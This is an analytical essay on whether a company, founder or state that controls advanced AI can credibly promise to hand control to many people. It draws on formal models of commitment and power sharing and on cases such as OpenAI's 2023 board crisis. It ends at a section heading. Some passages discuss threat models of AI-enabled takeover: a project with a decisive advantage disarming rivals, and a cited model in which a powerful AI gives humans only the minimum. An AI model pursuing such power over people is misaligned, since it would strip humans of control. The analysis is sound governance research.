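# How a single controller can credibly hand power to many

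## What a handover of control involves

A handover of control is a transfer of power from one actor to an institution that many people run. Founders have passed companies to trusts, rulers have given way to elected parliaments, and governments have transferred technical systems to international bodies. The actor usually promises the handover before making it, sometimes years before, and in the meantime everyone else has to judge whether the actor will keep the promise.

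OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made a loose promise of this kind. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), its chief executive Sam Altman and two colleagues wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. The next month Altman told a conference in San Francisco that nobody should trust one company with the technology, "and certainly not one person", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. He added that if OpenAI was "years down the road" and had not worked out how to start democratizing control, people should not trust it. Campaigners quoted that remark back to the company in *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly* (2023). Nearly three years on, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote again that democratic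 processes, and not the laboratories alone, should settle key decisions about AI. He named neither a process nor a date, and on the same page he kept OpenAI free to change its principles, so long as it was open about when and why.

The controller is the person, company, ruler or state that holds control now and has promised to share it. The recipients are the many who would receive control, together with the institution through which they would use it. Reneging means breaking the promise to hand over control. A controller seldom needs to refuse outright, and can instead delay, dilute the original offer or amend its terms. Delay is probably the hardest of these to call out, because a controller who has admitted that nobody knows how to design the mechanism can keep saying so for a long time, perhaps truthfully.

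Most sizable everyday promises rely on an outside enforcer, a party independent of the controller that can compel performance, such as a court backed by police. Promises about AI often lack one. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions. A government can still step in when it wants to. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that within weeks the White House had declared that companies must report security incidents and repair the harm. But an enforcer that acts only when it chooses does little to make a promise credible.

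A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because, when it falls due, the promiser will either benefit from keeping it or be unable to break it. *Time consistency*, a Money and Banking primer on economic policy, says that institutions have to make later policymakers worse off if they renege. A founder may make a sincere promise that suits everybody and find ten years later that it no longer suits the founder, which social scientists call a commitment problem. By then, the founder's job may also belong to somebody who never made the promise.

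### Income, voice and the power to overrule

Companies use the phrase "democratising AI" for quite different offers. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into wider use of AI systems, wider participation in building them, wider distribution of the profits and wider influence over decisions about AI. OpenAI combines several of these in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it says it wants the "benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" to be widely shared. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) These offers differ greatly in what the controller gives up.

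Sharing income costs the controller money but leaves it in charge of decisions. According to VandeHei and Allen, by October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, Elon Musk had pledged a share of his company SpaceX to every American child, and Altman had floated the idea of a 5% stake in OpenAI for the US government. At a hypothetical valuation of $2 trillion, the Anthropic pledge alone would be worth $100 billion, but none of these proposals would let the beneficiaries stop a company from releasing a model. Making the gift compulsory would not change this. Seger and colleagues describe a proposed "windfall clause", under which a firm would bind itself to donate part of its profits once they passed some large fraction of world output, for example 1%. That commitment might be credible, but it would cover only money.

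Access has a similar limit. People can do more with a capable AI system than without one, but The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that OpenAI can give everyone access and still be a central provider.

Giving people a voice comes closer to a handover, and it is easy to mistake for one. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, rank arrangements from 0 to 5 by how much decision-making power has moved from a controller without meaningful checks to a democratic process:

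| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The controller decides alone. |
| 1 | The controller consults the public when it likes, on a question it has picked, and interprets the answer itself. |
| 2 | The public process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the controller amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand. |
| 3 | The results bind the controller, which has no veto. |
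| 4 | An agreed condition, such as the planned release of a new model, starts a binding process automatically. |
| 5 | The recipients also control the rules on when and how such processes run. |

A controller hands over control only when others gain the power to overrule the controller. On this scale, that begins at level 3. Even at level 3, the power can be limited to a single binding vote on one question, at a time the controller chooses.

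Existing experiments are mostly low on the scale, or narrow. In 2023 Anthropic had a roughly representative sample of Americans propose and rate principles for an AI system to follow. The company removed duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. It later used one clause in training a publicly available model. Ovadya and colleagues place this at about level 1, since Anthropic had not bound itself to accept any of the results. They put Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for its rulings on whether individual posts stay up. The board's broader policy advice is not binding, and its members were never meant to represent users.

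A vote may let people express a view without giving them control. Buyers of Anthropic's shares at its stock market launch in November 2026 got one vote per share, but seven people, including the chief executive Dario Amodei, hold 50.1% of the voting power (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). On general shareholder matters, public shareholders can therefore lose even if they all vote the same way.

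### Formal and actual control

Suppose a company's charter lets the board of directors dismiss the chief executive. The board then has formal control, the legal right to decide. But if the staff would leave with the chief executive, the board cannot use that right without wrecking the company. It therefore lacks actual control, the practical ability to enforce a decision.

This is roughly what happened at OpenAI. In June 2023 Altman had cited the board's right to fire him as a reassurance, and on 17 November the board fired him. More than 700 of roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit, Fortune (2023) reported. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that four days after the dismissal Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* credits the reversal to an "irreplaceable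 labor force" and to Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier. Two months later, in an interview that Fortune (2024) covered, Altman said that the board "did have all of the power there", which was true in the formal sense.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the gap between having the right to decide and actually deciding. A superior has the right to decide, and a subordinate proposes projects. The superior learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the option she prefers. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, because a blind choice could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose, for illustration, that a board knows enough to judge one decision in five and its managers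 know enough to judge nine in ten. The board makes 20% of the decisions itself and approves the managers' choice in 72%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough, and nothing happens. The board could reverse any of the decisions in the 72%, but it has no good reason to.

So people with formal control can lose real control because they know too little, as in the model, or because they depend on others, as at OpenAI, where the directors had made a decision but could not get the company to go along with it. Both risks matter when power is handed to many people. Aghion and Tirole find that real authority shifts to the subordinate when the superior is overloaded or decisions are urgent. It also shifts when several people share the superior's role, since each gains less from intervening and may need the others' consent. A controller could give a large, busy assembly the right to decide, keep managing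 the daily work, and lose very little power.

Formal rights still matter. In the same model, once the right to decide has been transferred, the old holder can no longer overrule a well-informed recipient, and knowing this gives the recipient a reason to become well informed.

### What control of an AI developer consists of

In a company that builds advanced AI, control consists of at least six things, and a promise may cover only some of them. The two legal ones are board seats and amendment rights. Board seats matter because the board selects and oversees the chief executive, who in turn hires and manages the staff, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. Amendment rights are the power to change the charter and similar documents. A controller who alone holds them can take back board seats after handing them over, even if the recipients hold a majority.

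A handover of control also involves model weights and computing capacity. Model weights are the numbers that a system acquires in training and that determine how it responds, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. Computing capacity is the stock of specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, that a developer needs to train models and serve them to users. Weights are easy to copy and impossible to call back. Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to approved applicants, but somebody had leaked them a week later, as Seger and colleagues note. Chips stay where they are and often belong to another company. Anthropic's filing for its stock market launch disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). A company that leases out computing on that scale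 also holds some actual control, whatever the developer's charter provides.

Key staff, the people who know how to build and run the systems, showed their power in 2023, but it may not last. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its researchers. Threats to quit would carry less weight at a company that needed fewer people. That might help a board facing a popular chief executive, but it would equally help a chief executive who intended to renege despite staff objections.

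The right to train the successor model is the easiest part of a handover to leave out of a promise, and perhaps the most valuable. A controller who gives away the current system but keeps this right has given up something that is losing value. Whoever trains the successor also decides whose instructions and values it will follow. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on what the first project to build AGI might become, argues that by default such a project would have ultimate control over its AGI systems and over the future systems they build.

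### Who "the many" may be

In an interview quoted by Analytics India Magazine, Altman spoke of a board that would, over time, "include all of humanity". Practical proposals have to choose who receives control, whether voters, states, users, shareholders or trustees. Giving it to shareholders favours people with more money, and giving it to users excludes people whom a system affects but who don't use it. Seger and colleagues think decisions by volunteers who answer an open invitation have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. They see more promise in a random sample of the population that hears from experts and then deliberates.

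Sharing power among states raises the problem of how to weight their votes. Forethought calculates that with one vote per country, around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could win control by growing its population, which may become easy if digital citizens count. Forethought therefore prefers weights that reflect size at the start and then stay fixed, but concedes that these could become badly disproportionate over time.

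The number of recipients matters too. Forethought measures the difference in orders of magnitude. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, and including all of humanity adds only one or two more. On that scale, a transfer from one person to five trustees is an increase of about 0.7.

A controller can pressure five people, or choose them for their views, far more easily than it can a whole nation. The number of people who receive power is still a crude measure, since five conscientious trustees may serve the public better than a badly informed electorate would. At Anthropic, five trustees with no financial interest in the company can appoint a majority of its directors. The founders helped select the first trustees, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts" on the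 trustees' character. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) classes the body as a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people. Such a trust can take power from a founder without giving any of it to the public.

### Who would be handing over

With advanced AI, the controller might be a company's founders, one government, or a project that several governments run together. Forethought thinks a company is the least likely of these to end up ruling anyone, because its government starts with far more hard power and can monitor and seize it. Some people want governments to seize AI companies now, including Ackerman (2026), who argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not hold a technology this dangerous. But nationalisation would replace one controller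 with another, and the new one would command the police that an outside enforcer normally relies on. In a joint project, the other governments could at least resist if one turned authoritarian.

The hardest case is a controller with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Forethought explicitly speculates that the first project to build AI far beyond human ability might be able to disarm other militaries and prevent anyone else from catching up. The project could still give power back, but "that would be the project's choice". Courts, employees and the owners of data centres restrain a controller only while it needs or fears them, and a controller with this much power might not need or fear any of them.

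A handover of control raises two questions: why a controller who could keep power would give it up, and why anyone would believe beforehand that it will. Answering the first does not settle the second, because a controller may have excellent private reasons for letting go but no way to prove them to anyone else.

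## When keeping the promise pays

When a promise to hand over power falls due, the controller can keep it and live with the result, or hold on and take whatever punishment follows. Write *H* for the value that the controller places on life after the handover and *K* for the value of keeping power. *F* is the expected penalty for reneging, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If the controller faces this choice only once, and cares about nothing else, it hands over only if

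*H* ≥ *K* − *F*

In other words, the expected penalty must at least equal *K* − *H*, the gain from keeping power.

Suppose that keeping power is worth 30 to a founder and life after the handover is worth 20, so the founder would gain 10 by reneging. The founder sees a 50% chance that a court would punish a breach with a penalty of 30, which makes the expected penalty 15. The founder therefore does better by handing over, and anyone who knows these figures can believe the promise. Now suppose that, before the promise falls due, advanced AI raises the value of keeping power to 70. The gain from reneging is now 50 and the expected penalty is still 15, so the founder does better by keeping power, even if the promise was sincere. AI could also shrink the expected penalty. If it helped the founder hide the breach or win in court, and the chance of punishment fell from 50% to 10%, the expected penalty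 would be 3, less than even the original gain of 10.

Courts are only one source of penalties. In a model by the economist Roger Myerson, for example, supporters desert a ruler who cheats them.

### Needing people again

Many promises hold without a court because the two sides expect to deal with each other again. Suppose the cooperation of staff, lenders and governments is worth *b* a year to the controller, and all of them would withdraw it for good if the controller broke its promise. Breaking the promise brings a one-time gain, *G*. The controller weighs the two according to its patience, which economists express as a discount factor, *δ*, between 0 and 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit due next year is worth 90% of the same benefit today.

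The cooperation lost from next year onwards is then worth *bδ* + *bδ*² + *bδ*³ and so on, which adds up to *bδ* / (1 − *δ*). The controller keeps its promise if this sum is at least *G*, and rearranging gives the minimum patience:

*δ* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *b*)

If the controller would gain 10 by breaking the promise and cooperation is worth 2 a year, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.83 to keep the promise. If the gain rises to 50, the minimum rises to 0.96. If cooperation is worth nothing, because AI systems do the work and the controller has all the money and hardware it wants, the minimum is 1, so no controller that discounts the future at all will keep the promise.

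Even this may be too optimistic for a handover, since power usually benefits its holder every year. If reneging brings *g* a year from the start, the controller keeps its promise only if *δ* × *b* ≥ *g*. If a year of power is worth more than a year of cooperation, no amount of patience is enough, because a patient controller also values its future years in power.

Kings who borrowed money faced this choice repeatedly. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law 2005) retells economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of how English monarchs repudiated debts and once seized bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping. Lenders responded by charging kings more interest than they charged wealthy subjects. The prospect of higher interest did not always prevent the next default, least of all when the regime's survival was at stake, because a king who might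 soon lose his throne had little reason to worry about his credit ten years later.

After the revolution of 1688, only Parliament could authorise taxes, and judges gained security of tenure. Lenders came to trust the Crown, which could then borrow far more at much lower rates. So a controller can benefit from losing the ability to break its word, if it needs something from the people it reassures. AI companies that depend on outside money and rented data centres have such a need today. Law adds that the settlement moved the problem to Parliament, which can still repeal any law it makes. Those who receive power may be no better than the old controller at binding themselves.

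A controller that no longer needs others would have little reason to earn their trust. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a bargain between humans and an AI, and finds that an AI with enough bargaining power gives humans only enough to keep them acting as they already do. A founder who commanded such systems and cared only about their own share would have the same incentive.

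### When power shifts quickly

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that a bargain can fail even when both sides know everything relevant about each other, although people often blame such failures on secrecy or misjudgement. In Powell's model, two actors divide a flow of benefits in each period, and either can use force to lock in a share of the whole future flow. Force destroys some of the benefits, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off than fighting. One actor is weak now but will soon be strong. To prevent an attack in the meantime, it has to promise its opponent a good share of the future benefits, but once strong, it would no longer want to give up that share. Both sides foresee this, so the opponent attacks while it still has the advantage.

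Whether bargaining fails depends on how large and how fast the shift in power is. The rising actor can offer all that is being divided in the current period, plus whatever future share it would still be willing to give once it was strong. If its power grows slowly, these offers can be enough to prevent a fight. Bargaining fails when power shifts in a single period by more than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting.

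In Powell's simplest case, war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and the rising side's chance of winning increases by *s* from one period to the next. If the sides are patient enough, the declining side fights when *s* × (1 − *d*) > *d*. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, for example, the declining side fights when the increase is more than 25 percentage points. A deal is therefore possible if the rising side's chance goes from 30% to 50%, but not if it goes from 30% to 60%.

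A company that promises to share control of advanced AI later is like the rising side. Governments and employees can stop it now but may not be able to in a few years. If they expect a large, fast shift, they have a reason to seize the company or walk out early, even though everyone might prefer a shared outcome. Opening the company's books to them would not necessarily help. Powell points to Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

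Chadefaux (2011) objects in *Bargaining over power* that the rising side could give up some of its strength now instead of making promises about the future. In his two-period model, war never breaks out if states can bargain over their military capabilities as well as over territory, however large the shift in power. For an AI company, this suggests transferring votes or computing capacity today instead of promising to obey an assembly in 2035.

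The basic version of the result assumes that capabilities matter only for winning. That is roughly true of cannons, but the chips that could give an AI company dangerous power also earn its income. A company that gave them up might also fall behind competitors that had promised nothing. Chadefaux accepts that bargaining over power can be impossible or not worthwhile, for reasons that include third parties and domestic politics. Still, his argument suggests that it is useful for recipients of any promise to ask what the controller is giving up now.

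### Four ways to pay for credibility

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival states that, if it gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI, it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival. In their model, the state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The state sends a costly signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not, the state gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

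They consider four kinds of cost, which *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) distinguished by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does later. The table applies them to a controller that promises a handover.

| Kind of cost | When the controller pays | Example | Can an ill-meaning controller imitate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it reneges | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk | Yes, but a large enough penalty would make it keep the promise |
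| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A large, irrevocable gift | Yes |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | An unconditional commitment to fund a public body every year | Yes |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | A deposit with a third party | Yes, but a large enough deposit would make it keep the promise |

In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state will pay more than a restrained one to appear restrained, so sunk costs cannot show that a state is sincere. Suppose that a preventive war would cost the state 5 and that dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive state and nothing extra to a restrained one. The restrained state will spend up to 5 to avoid the war. The aggressive state will spend up to 55, because it avoids the war and then gets to dominate. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore deter the restrained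 one too. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the state pays them whether or not it shows restraint. By this logic, a founder who gives billions to charity while building very powerful AI gives outsiders little evidence about who will control it.

Tying hands and reducible costs do not reveal who is sincere either, because an aggressive state can make the same pledge or pay the same deposit. When they work, they change what the state will later want to do. If the penalty or forfeited deposit is at least as large as the gain from dominance, which is the one-off condition again, sincere and aggressive states alike keep the promise, and the rival no longer needs to know which type it faces. Reducible costs also don't require anyone to be angry enough to punish a breach, although a third party holding a deposit in escrow would have to keep it out of the state's reach.

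Quek tested the four kinds of cost in experiments and found that all of them could improve credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. So people can find a high sunk cost convincing even though, in Patell and Guest's setting, it carries no information. An ill-meaning controller could take advantage of this.

### Changes in power and in intentions

Patell and Guest identify two problems that AI makes worse. They call one the power-shift problem. A penalty has to deter the controller after it has gained power, and a sum that would hurt today might be trivial to a country or company that AI has made enormously rich. A bad reputation also matters less to a controller that depends less on others' goodwill. Patell and Guest doubt that it would stop mattering entirely, because a state might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they do not expect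 reputation alone to deter the controller.

The type-shift problem is that a controller's intentions may change before the promise falls due, because the people in charge change their minds or lose their posts. Suppose a breach would do the rival 100 units of harm and a preventive war would do it 10. Even if the rival trusts the present leaders completely, it will hold back only if it puts the chance of a change for the worse at 10% or less. In general, that chance must not exceed the harm to the rival from acting now divided by the harm from a breach, so the more harm a controller could do with its power, the less doubt others can tolerate. This assumes that the leaders would break the promise after such a change. A penalty that deterred them too would solve the problem, but it would have to outweigh whatever they expected to gain from dominance.

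Both problems arose in 2017, when OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company. Elon Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with him. His co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever feared type shift. They wrote to him that he might keep absolute control as the company approached AGI "despite current intent to the contrary" (reproduced in Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

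Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company on track to build AGI would matter much more than any individual. This is how employees would face the power-shift problem. The same email, which Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* also quotes, contains a warning against any structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

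OpenAI rejected Musk's terms. It had an interest in how the story looked because it was the defendant in his lawsuit, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the email was written during the negotiation, and its argument does not depend on who was right in court. The email's warning about leaving may have been premature, since in 2023 the threat of a mass departure was still strong enough to bring Altman back.

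### From restraint to sharing control

A state that promises its rivals restraint keeps its word by doing nothing, and a large attack would be hard to miss. A controller that promises to share power has to act to keep its word. If it does nothing, people may not be sure when it broke the promise, so any penalty needs a clear date or test. But restraint has to last as long as the state's advantage does, while a handover that moves actual as well as formal control leaves the old controller less able to go back on it. A change of heart is therefore most dangerous before the transfer.

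Rival states can threaten a preventive war, so the United States has a reason to sacrifice something to make its promises credible. But most people can do very little to a company whose promises they don't believe. Unless investors, staff or a government would act on the public's behalf, the company may see no reason to bind itself.

Public anger might be a stronger deterrent in a handover, though. Patell and Guest question whether American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country gained. Breaking a promise to hand over power would harm the voters themselves if they had expected to receive it.

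The restrained state in the model is also an unusually easy case, because it gains nothing from dominance and so gives up nothing by holding back. A well-meaning founder does lose something in a handover, and may believe that an elected assembly would run the company worse. So even a founder with good intentions may need to face a penalty for backing out.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would get one or want to exploit it. Modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent a war. It could also be enough to dissuade a government from seizing an AI company. This is less comforting to the recipients, because they want control, and a somewhat lower risk of disaster is a poor substitute for it.

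### Promises kept from conviction

Some people give up power because they think it is right. George Washington resigned as commander-in-chief in December 1783, after winning the war, and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms. The inequality can account for conviction, since someone who would be ashamed to cling to power puts a lower value on keeping it and may need no outside penalty. But other people have to recognise that conviction beforehand.

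Washington's contemporaries had better evidence than most people get that a leader will give up power. He had served under the authority of Congress for eight years, and he resigned within months of the peace, which left little time for him to change. A controller that promises to share control of advanced AI may not have to deliver for many years, and by then it may hold a kind of power that nobody has held before. Its good behaviour in the meantime is weak evidence that it will keep the promise, because an ill-meaning controller will also behave well while it still needs other people.

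Even people who trusted Washington worried about who would come next. In *Thomas Jefferson to George Washington*, a letter of April 1784, Jefferson described objections to the Society of the Cincinnati, a hereditary association of army officers that Washington headed. Its critics credited the "moderation and virtue of a single character" with probably saving the revolution from ending, as most others had, in a loss of liberty. But they objected that the society would outlast Washington. He "is not immortal", they said, and one of his successors as its head might be ambitious in a worse way.

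Small yearly risks add up. Suppose that observers are 80% sure of a founder's sincerity, and that each year there is a 5% chance that the founder changes course or is succeeded by somebody who does not feel bound by the promise. After ten years, the chance that a sincere person is still in charge is about 48%. Choosing leaders with a record of restraint would improve the odds somewhat. Patell and Guest recommend this but consider it weak on its own, partly because nobody can be confident that the restraint would last once a leader had overwhelming power.

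A founder who sincerely intends to share power therefore has good reason to give up some control early, while still willing to. If the founder waits, outsiders will find it hard to tell that founder from one who never meant to share it.

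## Supporters and rivals who can punish a broken promise

Courts may not be able to punish a controller who breaks a promise, because the controller may command them or be rich enough to outlast them. Political economists have therefore studied how people with no judge to turn to still get what a ruler promised them. The usual explanation is that these people can hurt the ruler by refusing to fight for him, refusing to lend him money or rebelling, which gives him a reason to keep his promises.

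### Why a ruler gains from having a court

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, imagines an island whose ruler collects a revenue of *R* a year. Challengers turn up at random, on average *λ* times a year, and the ruler has to beat each of them to stay in power. For this he needs captains, who might be officers with troops or party workers who deliver votes. If he has *n* captains and his rival has *m*, his chance of winning is

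*p* = *n*ˢ / (*n*ˢ + *m*ˢ)

The exponent *s* measures how much numbers matter. Equal forces always have an even chance of winning. When *s* is 1.5, a side with twice as many captains wins about 74% of the time.

Each battle costs a captain *c*, in effort and danger, and he collects his reward only if his side wins. He will fight only if the leader promises him a yearly income *y* of at least

*y* = *c* × (*δ* + *λ*) / *p*

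Here *δ* is a yearly discount rate, such as 5%, not the discount factor it stood for earlier. Captains demand more when they expect frequent battles and less when they expect to win, so each cares how many others have joined.

The leader's temptation comes after the victory, when he has the throne, no challenger in sight and a long list of people to pay. Ruling is then worth

*V* = (*R* − *ny*) / (*δ* + *λ* − *λp*)

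Each captain he cheats saves him *y* a year but somewhat lowers his chance of winning the next battle. Whether he cheats depends on who would hear about it.

Myerson calls a leader absolute if his captains cannot compare notes. A captain whom he cheats will desert him, but the others notice nothing. Such a leader can keep *n* captains only if he pays the minimum income and would not gain by secretly dropping some or all of them:

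*V*(*n*, *y*) ≥ *V*(*k*, *y*) for every *k* from 0 to *n*

A royal court, in the sense of a regular gathering of the leading supporters, changes this. The captains meet, and even an empty chair tells them that something is wrong. If the court is weak, they all desert the ruler when the next challenger arrives. Until then he keeps the entire revenue, which is worth *R* / (*δ* + *λ*) to him. He therefore pays his captains only if

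(*R* − *ny*) / (*δ* + *λ* − *λp*) ≥ *R* / (*δ* + *λ*)

A strong court can depose a ruler as soon as he breaks a promise, which would leave him with nothing. He therefore pays what he promised as long as ruling is worth anything to him.

In Myerson's numerical example, the revenue is 90 a year, the discount rate is 5%, a challenger arrives every five years on average, a battle costs each captain 5, and *s* is 1.5. Suppose the ruler and his rivals have 30 captains each. The ruler wins half his battles, so each captain needs an income of 5 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 2.5 a year. Together the captains cost him 75 a year, which leaves him 15, and ruling is worth 15 / 0.15, or 100.

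If the ruler quietly stops paying five of his captains, his chance of winning the next battle falls only from 50% to 43%, and the value of ruling rises to about 168. Captains who cannot share information with each other should expect this and stay at home. A weak court does not solve the problem either, because the ruler could cheat everyone and enjoy 90 / 0.25, or 360, until the next challenger arrives. Only a strong court limits his choice to 100 or nothing.

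The ruler benefits from creating a body that can bring him down, because without it nobody would have fought for him and he would not have won the throne.

The example also shows why rare challenges are bad for a weak court. Its members can hope for at most a share *p* × *λ* / (*δ* + *λ*) of the revenue, which is 40% here, but they need 83%. If a challenger came only once in fifty years, the maximum would be about 14%. A controller with a decisive strategic advantage might never face a serious challenger again. A threat to desert it at the next challenge would then be worthless, and only people who could remove it at once would have any leverage over it.

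### Whom a court protects

Courtiers punish a ruler for cheating other courtiers, but they may not care if he cheats people they regard as outsiders, and most recipients of a handover are outsiders. According to Myerson, though, supporters can also enforce other obligations, even a written constitution, if they take a breach as a sign that the leader might cheat them next. They are more likely to see a breach this way if he kept proclaiming his loyalty to the constitution while he was winning their trust. By the same reasoning, employees and investors are more likely to defend an AI company's promise to the public if the founder used that promise to recruit them.

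Members of a ruling group also have a reason to keep it small. In a version of Myerson's model where the captains rule jointly and split the revenue equally, they prefer a group of 22 to a group of 30 when their rivals have 30 captains, even though a smaller group loses more battles. So a founder who transfers power to a few trustees or directors may create new opponents of transferring it any further.

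A ruler can also target the members of a council one at a time. *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* (Li, Roland and Xie, 2023) models a king who may seize a councillor's property unless enough of the other councillors vote against it. Under any rule short of unanimity, at least one councillor is always at risk. This makes the throne worth fighting for, and everybody may end up fighting over it. If the councillors have little solidarity, only an individual veto removes the danger. If they have more, judges can protect them, as long as enough of those judges can never join the council. If the king decides which constitutional changes come to a vote, a council without individual vetoes approves a dictatorship, because each member expects to fight for the throne anyway and wants it to be worth more.

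Tyrants such as Stalin abused their own courtiers and stayed in power by making them too suspicious of each other to act together. Myerson treats these cases as exceptions in which the early supporters misjudged their leader, but the early supporters of any controller could make the same mistake.

### When a passing threat wins a permanent vote

People outside the court have some leverage if they can revolt. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people likely to tax them. In their model, a poor majority can always overthrow the elite, but revolution is worthwhile only in some periods, which occur with probability *q*. In those periods, the elite can tax itself and hand out the money, or extend the vote.

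Handing out money is cheaper, but the payments last only as long as the danger. If *q* is below a threshold, dangerous periods are rare, so the poor know that the payments will soon stop and would rather revolt while they can. The elite then prefers to extend the vote, because this lets the majority go on setting taxes in quiet years. If *q* is above the threshold, dangerous periods are common enough that the poor can expect more money soon, and temporary payments keep the peace.

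So a strong popular movement may win less institutional power than a weak one. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced the welfare state.

Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, uses a simpler model that is easier to illustrate with numbers. Suppose an opposition would win a revolt 60% of the time and the fighting would permanently destroy a quarter of the country's output. Revolt is then worth 45% of output in every period. The most generous temporary offer gives the opposition all the output in periods when revolt is a threat and nothing in other periods. With a discount factor of 0.85, that offer is worth about 32% of output in every period if the threat arises in one period in five, which is too little to prevent revolt. If the threat arises in half of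 periods, the offer is worth about 57%, and the opposition accepts.

Employees and governments that are losing power over an AI company are in the same position as the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model when the poor can rarely threaten the elite. They have good reason to reject one-off benefits and demand lasting rights. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take the vote back. If a controller could cancel an assembly's powers once the threat had passed, those powers would be only a temporary benefit.

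The British record fits the theory fairly well. Parliament extended the vote to more people in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. These figures show that the vote had consequences, but not that fear was the reason for granting it. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, party competition and middle-class pressure all contributed, especially to votes for women. They still consider the threat of revolution the main reason Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave the vote to the poor.

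### Offices that bind nobody

Many dictators have parliaments, cabinets with several ethnic groups and elections with several parties. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that such arrangements share power only if they give the other side some of the benefits of rule and enough power to hurt the ruler if he takes those benefits back. Saudi Arabia, for instance, meets only the first condition. Its citizens get well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but they cannot force the state to keep providing them.

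Institutions can punish a ruler for breaking a promise, but only if they are already strong. Meng and colleagues call this a Catch-22. A ruler who could close parliament with little consequence cannot reassure anyone by giving them seats in it. After Sudan's change of regime in 2019, the army promised elections within 39 months, but people had little reason to believe it because no institution constrained the army. Many ruling parties are also too weak to outlast the leader who founded them. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) notes that there is still limited evidence for the conventional view that legislatures help autocrats make credible promises to insiders.

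Where institutions are weak, supporters and rivals need force of their own to hold a ruler to a promise. A separate minister of defence, who deals directly with the generals, can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to remove him. Rebels who keep their weapons after a peace deal can return to war. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine find that regimes founded by rebels typically last a very long time, and they attribute this to power sharing between the leader and his commanders. The leader had to delegate to them to win battles, and their shared history made later bargains credible.

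By this standard, a public advisory council at an AI company shares power only if its members can punish the company for breaking its promises, for example by blocking a new model.

### The danger of arming the recipients

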